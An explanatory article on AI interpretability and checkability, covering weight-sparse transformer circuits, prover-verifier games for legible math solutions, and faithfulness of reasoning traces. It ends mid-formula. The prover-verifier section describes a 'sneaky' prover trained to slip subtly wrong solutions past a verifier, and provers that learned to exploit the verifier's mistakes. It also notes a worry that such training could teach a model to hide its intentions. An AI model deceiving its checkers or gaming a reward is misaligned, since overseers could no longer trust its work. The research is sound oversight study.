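A language model uses a neural network to calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. A *neuron* is a number that the network computes from the text as an intermediate result. A *weight* is a number, set during training to improve the predictions, that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. A *circuit* is a set of neurons and connections that produces one particular behaviour, such as closing a bracket. Circuits in ordinary models are hard to find because, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to have many different functions.

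Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this tangle by training transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, with most of the weights at exactly zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. They measured how much easier the circuits were to isolate and how much capability the models lost.

### Keeping only the largest weights

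Ordinary training changes every weight slightly after each batch of text. Gao and colleagues added a step after each change that keeps only the largest weights in every table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If the limit was two weights per table, a table holding 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later change makes it large enough.

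The models began training with all their weights, and the limit on nonzero weights usually tightened over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network, so each concept is more likely to end up in one place. All the models learned from Python code, which is more regular than English.

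### Circuit size as a measure

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between parts of the network. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text (mean ablation), so the rest of the network still receives a typical value from it but no information about the current input. An algorithm then adjusted the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible.

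The error measure is the *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over many examples. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. A circuit's size is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect two of its nodes. A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes over the tasks, and lower is better. The geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, it is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

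Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one, an ordinary model that uses nearly all its weights. Both had the same pretraining loss, measured on general Python code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and this held for targets stricter and looser than 0.15. When they switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

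### How one circuit closes a quotation

The clearest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, chooses the closing quotation mark. For example, the correct continuation of `print("hello` is a double quotation mark.

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It skips the word in between and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
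3. A positive signal there raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative signal raises the probability of a single one.

A programmer might write the rule by hand this way. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The others presumably matter for other text. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

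The bracket task better shows how such a description can be useful. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from this. In a very long nested list, the length would dilute the average and the model would wrongly close only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list would raise the average, and the model would wrongly close two. The complete model made both errors, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. However, this circuit was much more entangled. Its six main channels had 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description had another 1,217.

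### The capability-interpretability frontier

Gao and colleagues charted each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size, both of which should be low, to find the Pareto frontier. There are two ways to move a model on this chart:

- If the total number of weights stays the same and more of them are zero, the circuits shrink but the loss rises. This moves the model along the frontier.
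- If the number of nonzero weights stays the same and the network gets wider, both the loss and the circuit size improve. This moves the frontier itself.

In the second result, the wider model has no more working connections than the narrow one, but it has more places to put them. A 100-by-100 table with 1,000 nonzero weights averages ten per row, while a 200-by-200 table with the same number averages five. In the wider model, training can choose among far more patterns of connection, and the average neuron has fewer connections to trace. By contrast, more training text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

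Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found a similar pattern when they allowed only a few neurons per layer to be active at once, without making the weights sparse. From 35 small models trained on children's stories, they estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They also had a language model describe what 100 neurons respond to, then use each description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for their main sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with equal loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model of equal width scored only 66.7%, so the gain came mostly from sparsity rather than width.

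In both experiments, a larger model could make up for the capability lost to sparsity. The trade-off between capability and interpretability therefore applies when model size is fixed, and a developer can avoid it by paying for a larger model.

### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing, both to train and to run, than dense models of similar capability. They explain in an appendix that AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form blocks. The chip must either process mostly zeros or fall back on its general-purpose units. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its block units and about 60 trillion on the rest.

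Some of the waste looks avoidable, such as neurons that stop responding to anything during training. But Gao and colleagues think even special hardware could not make these models as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to its own place. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. They don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

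For predicting re-arrest, the interpretable model was about as accurate as the alternatives and took little computation to find. Among language models, the Rashomon set also contains interpretable members, since an equally capable sparse model exists, but reaching one takes hundreds of times as much computation. With a fixed computing budget, the sparse model is much less capable. In the forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao speaks of a "terrible cost" and regards having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts in return for clean circuits.

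### Bridges to ordinary models

Even if sparse models need too much compute for practical use, they might still help to explain the dense models that people do use. For this purpose, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of *bridges*. A bridge converts the dense model's internal values at one point into the sparse model's values at the same point, and back. Training rewarded calculations that began in one model and finished in the other for giving nearly the same prediction as the dense model alone.

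Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one interpretable value in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. With a double-quoted string as input, they altered the value that records the type of quotation mark, and the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a value that helps to show whether a line should end in a colon, and the dense model shifted in the right direction, but less. The results cover only two examples in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. The method still requires training a sparse model, although they suggest that covering only a narrow subject, such as deception, could save computing.

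Later methods start from an existing model and need much less compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes further training that removes connections between tokens as long as the loss stays near a target. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, 0.44% of these connections remained, and the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the tasks tested on OLMo and the smaller GPT-2, the circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer attention edges. However, the method makes only attention sparse, so the other half of the network, which holds most of its neurons, remains as tangled as before.

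*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each of the 48 main weight tables in GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse tables, then tuned the remaining numbers. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 using 20.6 million tokens of text, while a sparse model trained from scratch with about as many nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 using 2.9 billion. The smaller figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2 originally, so it understates the total training text, but the comparison is fair for anyone who already has a dense model and wants to understand it, which is the usual situation. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, the sparse-trained model's circuits failed the test of necessity.

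This suggests that much of the training penalty comes from starting from scratch. However, Yan and colleagues have replaced a whole model only at GPT-2's size, and they replaced just one table in a model with 27 billion weights.

### Small circuits that mislead

All these comparisons use a circuit's smaller size as a sign that it is easier to understand. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that size is only a proxy, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows how that proxy can fail.

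Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and repeated the main experiment with three tasks. In two of them, the sparse models had smaller circuits, as expected. In the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models did. He then checked whether the circuits reflect what the complete model does, starting with a nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model trained on stories should have a circuit for this, but the pruning algorithm found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" correctly, which the model really does, had about 10 nodes.

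A likely explanation, from a commenter on Drori's post, is that with so many nodes to choose from, an algorithm can switch off a set whose effects happen to cancel out and give the desired answer. The algorithm may therefore create a circuit that the original model doesn't use.

Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the examples used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, and the complete model was right 81% of the time in those cases. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were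 small and accurate on the pruning examples but followed the second rule, so they gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

Drori points out that his evidence is about the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. He froze nodes at zero instead of at their average because this gave smaller circuits. He now suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. If he is right, freezing nodes at zero improved the interpretability score but made the explanations less faithful.

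The bracket circuit stands up better to this objection, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors in the complete model. But they examined circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, so the figure of 16 relies mostly on automatic pruning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

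A different measure can reverse the result. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off than if its exact strength matters. When Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, the circuits generally tolerated this constraint better in models with more nonzero weights. The results were noisy, but by this measure extra sparsity seems to make a model harder to understand.

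### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters, across all kinds of text. Without pruning the model or hand-picking tasks, they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

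To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied. A rule passed only if this undid at least 75% of the damage from the removal, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The first model is from Gao and colleagues, and the next two are Drori's.

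| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same design and training text. On the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. The dense models' rates fell furthest under stricter testing, so many of their rules had fitted chance patterns in one text sample. These results are good evidence that sparsity changes the network itself and does not merely suit a particular pruning algorithm.

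Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Among the weights with the largest effect on predictions, about a quarter had one. These rates vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules can also refer only to nearby words, so a weight that tracks something over a whole paragraph would have no reliable rule. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

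### Who can use the understanding

Gao and colleagues needed roughly one researcher-day to interpret each circuit by hand, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple, such as one that chooses between two quotation marks. OpenAI accepts that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues hope that AI systems will take over much of the interpretation, but they think it possible that capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

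The people who read the circuits were experts in neural networks. Gao and colleagues did not test whether anyone else could predict a model's behaviour from a circuit diagram, or whether a circuit with 16 times fewer edges is much easier to follow. The results of such a test could be disappointing, since Bell and colleagues found that people did no better with supposedly interpretable models than with black boxes. Anyone can read the three rules for predicting re-arrest in a minute and object to one of them, but nothing comparable exists for a sparse language model.

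Ordinary users therefore gain little directly. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain could not judge the reply from a diagram of nodes and edges. An answer that is easy to check would help her more. She might benefit indirectly if specialists find a fault, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, and the developer corrects it.

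## Accuracy against checkability in written solutions

People who don't understand the network behind a chatbot may still be able to check what it writes. If a model shows its working on an arithmetic problem, for example, a reader can look for a false step. However, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to get more answers right can make its working harder to check.

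Researchers at OpenAI trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. As a baseline, they had the model write many solutions, and a program rewarded each one that ended in the right answer. Accuracy rose, but the writing deteriorated. The model began to solve the problem in several ways within each solution, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The reward depended almost entirely on the answer, so little in the training kept the text readable.

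The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, allowing 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Across almost 16,000 judgements, people were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on those it wrote before this training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where users most need to be able to check.

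### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues describe checking in terms of a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a *verifier*, which gives each solution a score from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). For a problem *x* and a solution *z*, let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if *z* ends in the right answer and 0 if it does not, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score. A helpful prover *h* is checkable if two conditions hold:

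- *Completeness:* the prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. For every problem *x*, correct(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- *Soundness:* no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. For every such prover *s* and every problem *x*, if correct(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0.

A verifier can satisfy completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool. They tested the verifier by training other provers to attack it and counting the training steps until an attack succeeded. Such tests can't prove soundness, because a different attack might have worked sooner.

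Both conditions define a correct solution by its final answer alone, so a solution with a false step in the middle counts as correct if that answer is right.

### A game between provers and a verifier

To train a checkable prover, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game with three roles:

- the verifier earns its reward by scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones;
- the helpful prover earns its reward by writing correct solutions that the verifier scores highly;
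- the "sneaky" prover earns its reward by writing incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

One large model plays both provers, taking the role given in its instructions. The verifier is a much smaller model. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds and then train the prover against it. An error that one verifier missed becomes a training example for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find errors that are harder to detect.

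The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In an early solution, it approached a question about unsold lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons and charges each person $100. The rest of the method is sound, but the division gives 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75.

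The results depended on how the researchers balanced the rewards. In the version that worked best, a solution that convinced the verifier less than average earned a penalty even if it was correct. In a version that put correctness first, the two provers soon wrote in different styles, and the verifier could probably do well by recognising the style rather than checking the mathematics. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, it often learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and its accuracy fell below 20%.

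### The legibility tax

After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and people could judge its solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the gain in accuracy, which implies that the starting model got about 40% right.

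The game produced a model that was more accurate and easier to read than the starting model. It was also easier to read than the model trained only for correctness, but less accurate. The size of this accuracy gap depends on when training stops. Earlier in its training, the correctness-only model was less accurate but easier to read, so stopping sooner would have narrowed the gap. Kirchner and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

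The human evidence is stronger for the helpful prover than for the sneaky one. In the main trial, participants saw only solutions that were meant to be correct, so the errors were accidental. They saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, which the researchers admit was potentially flawed. Ten people, with a minute per solution, worked through the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, and Kirchner and colleagues take this as a sign that errors which fool a small verifier also fool people. But the participants may simply have become tired. Practice would have raised their accuracy, which could have hidden a steeper fall. So nobody knows how well people would check the work of a model that had learned to mislead them, which is the case soundness concerns.

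### How strong the verifier should be

The small verifier represents a person less capable than the model. Kirchner and colleagues varied its size, measured by the amount of computing used in its initial training.

| Verifier's computing, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | The helpful prover improves over the rounds |
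| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility; the verifier gets no harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the solution to a question about a man's age consisted of a long series of promises to define useful notation, followed by an answer in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a weak verifier can't check anything. When the prover and verifier are equally strong, the sneaky prover may anticipate the verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out that better training settings would have helped at both extremes. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

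The method assumes that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from much harder mathematics. Three models each judged the steps of their own solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. This is a low bar, because a model that called every step correct would match its own success rate. The result also doesn't show whether a small model can check a large one, because each model checked its own work.

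### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions, because they had required the model to find the answer and justify it in a single text. They suggested training a second model to turn the first model's working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee tried a version of this in February 2026.

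A *solver* is first trained only to get the right answer and then left unchanged. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's text and writes a new solution. In its "faithful" role, the translator is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it is rewarded for writing a convincing solution with a wrong answer, and it is shown the correct answer so that it can avoid giving that answer.

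Kim and Lee also removed correctness from the definition of completeness. They require only that the verifier accepts the solution when the prover's answer is correct. This is more sensible, since a solver that fails on hard problems may still give checkable solutions to others.

The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
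| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with the older game | 22.3% |

Rewriting reduced the number of correct answers by about one across the whole test. The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, which is unsurprising because the translator's instructions included the solver's answer and a requirement to end with it.

The experiment was small, with 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-weight verifier. The 22.3% is also not a fair measure of what Kirchner and colleagues achieved. Kim and Lee changed several details of the older game and stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky prover was no longer catching up. The resulting gap of almost 35 points is much larger than the original 20, so the weaker model or the changes may have hurt the older method's results.

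Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. From reading samples, they report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but one sample shows that this doesn't always make a solution easier to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator included every step. After eight rounds, it calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator made the same calculation and answered 126. The two solutions are almost identical until the last line, so a reader has to supply the missing step to find out which is right.

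The translator also inherits the solver's errors, which affected 43% of the test problems. When the solver is wrong, the training reward discourages the most convincing rewrites, but the translator must still keep the wrong answer. Only a test with readers could show whether they notice these errors.

### A possible second cause

Kim and Lee name another possible cause of the tax. In their version of the older game, the model had to write its proof without first working out the answer. The new system may have regained accuracy because it could work out the answer first, and not because the two tasks had separate rewards. They suggest testing this by letting the single model reason before it writes.

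Experiments on output formats make this explanation plausible. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer science, mathematics and logic questions in fixed formats such as JSON, which software uses to exchange data. Format instructions alone lowered the average accuracy of six openly available models by about 1 to 7 percentage points. Most of the loss disappeared when a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer, or when it reasoned before writing. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy with the same instructions. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that a required structure does harm mainly when it applies during the reasoning, and recommends that weaker models reason first on hard tasks.

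A Llama 2 model that gets 57% of school problems right after training fits that description. But these experiments support the second cause only indirectly, because a data format differs from a clear argument. If the second cause is the main one, a developer could avoid much of the tax by letting the model think before it writes, without training a translator.

### Larger tests

Many current models already separate the two tasks to some extent. A reasoning model first works through the problem in a long text called a reasoning trace, then writes an answer for the user. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reports that the traces of several models can be hard to read even when the answer is clear.

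In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. They gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of each trace and recorded how often the small models then answered correctly. A reasoning model's accuracy had a weak negative correlation (−0.39) with how much its traces helped the small models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, with 81% of its answers correct, but ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy, with 70%, and first for helpfulness, so an accurate model can also write helpful traces.

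This suggests that the tension is not unique to OpenAI's 2024 experiment, but the finding is a correlation across existing models and is weak evidence about causes. Helping a weaker model finish a problem is also different from helping a person check it. Longer traces generally scored higher, and several of the best averaged around 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which nobody could check in 45 seconds. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that small models were better at spotting wrong mathematical solutions in traces from the models that scored well. For graduate science questions, this advantage disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because the checker lacked the necessary facts.

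A training experiment gives some reason to think that making solutions easier to check need not reduce accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) cut a model's solution at a random point and passed the first part to a smaller model. The larger model earned an extra reward if the smaller one finished the problem correctly. Compared with training for correct answers and proper formatting alone, this raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.0% on one set of school problems, from 76.2% to 77.0% on a set of competition problems, and from 11.6% to 14.8% on a much harder set. However, the experiment included no model trained to write convincing wrong solutions and no human readers, so it doesn't show that errors in the solutions are easy to find.

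No one seems to have published a repeat of the original trial with people. On present evidence, the tax looks more like a result of how researchers trained these models than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and checkability, since rewriting a solution need not change its answer. A harder limit applies when a correct answer has no written justification that a reader could check. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words.

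### Polished proofs in research mathematics

School problems no longer show how models perform at the limit of their ability. First Proof, a set of research-level problems, tests whether AI systems can write proofs that experts can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company passed text back and forth between an internal model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. In February 2026 OpenAI believed that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had initially thought the same of a sixth but later judged it wrong, so the help with checking and presentation had not made the error obvious.

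Expert referees graded 39 AI solutions to a later set of ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the solutions tended to explain routine parts in great detail and pass over the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or papers that did not contain the claimed result. The library example has the same fault on a small scale, because the translator wrote out the easy multiplication but left out the step that decided the answer.

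Polished writing can make such gaps harder to find. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a proof can be "too slickly written", with easy and difficult steps presented in the same way. Human authors often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (an intermediate result), which show readers where to look. The paper also considers a long AI-generated proof that passes verification although nobody understands it. If the verifier is a reliable computer program, such a proof could meet both formal conditions for checkability and still be illegible to every mathematician.

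### A checkable solution is not an account of the model's reasoning

Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's text. Their definition doesn't require the solution to describe what produced the answer, which is the usual meaning of "faithful". The translator is instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but the training reward depends only on the final answer and on how convincing the verifier finds the text.

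A solver might get the library problem right because its training data contained a nearly identical one, or because two of its mistakes cancel out. A translator can still write that 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. A reader who checks these steps has good reason to accept the answer, but little reason to expect the solver to get the next problem right, because the steps don't describe how it actually found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have legible solutions without explainable reasoning, or the reverse.

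A reader can check every step of a published proof without learning where its argument came from. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported on an AI-generated result about packing balls in spaces of many dimensions. The proof used, without attribution, an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The text did not show whether the model had learned the argument from that paper or arrived at it independently.

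Giving readers the solver's original text would help only partly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) measured how much each step of a trace mattered by restarting the model 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote in two similar-looking steps that it might have made an error and should check. One step had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. A model trained for this task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but poorly on those that ended in a right one.

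Developers still have a reason to keep the original text and leave it out of the legibility training. Kirchner and colleagues worry that pressure to make a model's working look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. A developer who uses a separate translator can give users the rewritten solution and keep the unedited working for people who investigate faults.

For a school problem or a theorem, how a solution was found hardly matters if the reader can check all of it, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on its origin. How it was found matters much more when the reader can't tell from the written reasons whether the decision was right. In the earlier example of a loan refused because of a postcode, a clerk could confirm every figure in a translator's argument about income, and the applicant would still not know the real reason.

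## Coherence, readability and faithfulness in reasoning traces

Readers who cannot check an answer themselves may turn to the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer. A trace can be coherent and pleasant to read but still wrong. Suppose a patient's record gives a weight of "154" without a unit, and a doctor asks a model for the daily dose of a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram. The model takes the weight as kilograms, calculates a dose of 1,540 milligrams and warns that this exceeds the drug's maximum of 1,000. But the nurse recorded the weight in pounds, so the patient weighs 70 kilograms and needs 700 milligrams. Each step in the trace follows clearly from the one before, so a reader who looks only for contradictions will miss the mistake.

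A trace can also be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore assesses explanations for faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether they help people reach their goals).

### Giving one model's trace to another

Researchers can test what a trace conveys by giving it to a different model and seeing what that model answers. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) did this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* with five reasoning models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which involves calculating clinical values from patients' notes, and 100 examples of a task that requires working out an instruction from five input-output pairs. Another model first deleted sentences in the traces that stated the answer, so the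 receiving models could not simply copy it.

For the medical questions, accuracy is the share of answers that match the benchmark's answer key. Consistency is the share of pairs of models that give the same answer after receiving the same trace:

consistency = pairs that agree ÷ all pairs

Five models form ten pairs. If three models answer 12 and two answer 15, three pairs agree on 12 and one pair agrees on 15, so consistency is 4/10, or 40%. If all five answer 12, consistency is 100%, even if the correct answer is 20. (The instruction task has free-text answers, so the researchers scored how similar the texts were.)

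Sharing traces raised consistency from 25% to 66% on the medical questions and from 54% to 62% on the instruction task. But more than a third of the agreements on the medical questions must have been on wrong answers, because average accuracy with shared traces was about 40% at best, and two models can agree on the right answer only when both are right.

The table shows how accuracy on the medical questions depended on the source of the trace.

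| Trace supplied | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average of all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% | 29% |
| The model's own | 24% | 43% | 32% |
| From the 1.5-billion-weight model | 15% | 24% | 23% |
| From GPT-OSS-20B | 44% | 43% | 39% |

A good trace more than doubled OpenThinker's accuracy, while traces from the smallest model nearly halved GPT-OSS-20B's. GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger model, did better with no trace, so it evidently followed reasoning that it could have improved on.

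Training can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models, one DeepSeek and one Llama, on the medical questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They then gave each model's traces to the original five models. Training the DeepSeek model raised consistency from 11% to 39%, but the five models' accuracy with its traces stayed at about 30%. Training the Llama model raised consistency from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

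Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with reference answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out that the word is often used this way, and that such agreement is not the same as truth. MedCalc-Bench illustrates the difference, because its makers later corrected some of its reference answers. Pal and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected answers and found the same trends in consistency.

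### What readers liked

The same researchers asked 15 people who work in computer science or healthcare research to rate traces for medical problems. The traces came from two single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, and from two combinations of models. In a combination, two models propose short continuations, a third picks the one it scores as most predictable, and the process repeats until the trace is complete. Participants rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed and how confident they were that they had understood. They also ranked the traces.

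Ratings rose with both consistency and accuracy, but were more closely related to consistency. Pal and colleagues advise caution because they compared only four sources. The five models' average accuracy also varied only from 38% to 40% depending on which source's traces they used, so the study was unlikely to reveal a strong link between accuracy and ratings even if readers were good at spotting errors. Many participants lacked the medical knowledge to use the traces for a real calculation, so they could only judge how the traces read.

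Readers had strong preferences about style. On a five-point scale, they rated the steps from DAPO-Qwen-32B more than a point clearer than those from GPT-OSS-20B, although the two models' traces led to almost the same accuracy.

### Training for several properties at once

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, tried to train models for interpretability, faithfulness and reliability together. By interpretability they mean that people can easily follow the trace, and by reliability they mean that the model assesses its own work and states a well-calibrated confidence. Their models write every trace in six parts:

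1. a restatement of the problem;
2. a list of the facts and conditions;
3. a plan;
4. the step-by-step working, which refers back to the first three parts;
5. the final answer;
6. a self-assessment, with a confidence from 0 to 10.

In the first stage of training, the existing model Qwen3-8B wrote traces in this format for 10,000 mathematics problems. The researchers discarded the traces with wrong answers, which left about 8,000. Most of these expressed high confidence, so the researchers lowered some of the confidence scores. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights to imitate the traces.

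The second stage used reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, of which Qwen3-8B had failed 1,400. For each problem the model wrote four attempts, and each attempt earned

reward = ¼ × (correctness + format + references + confidence)

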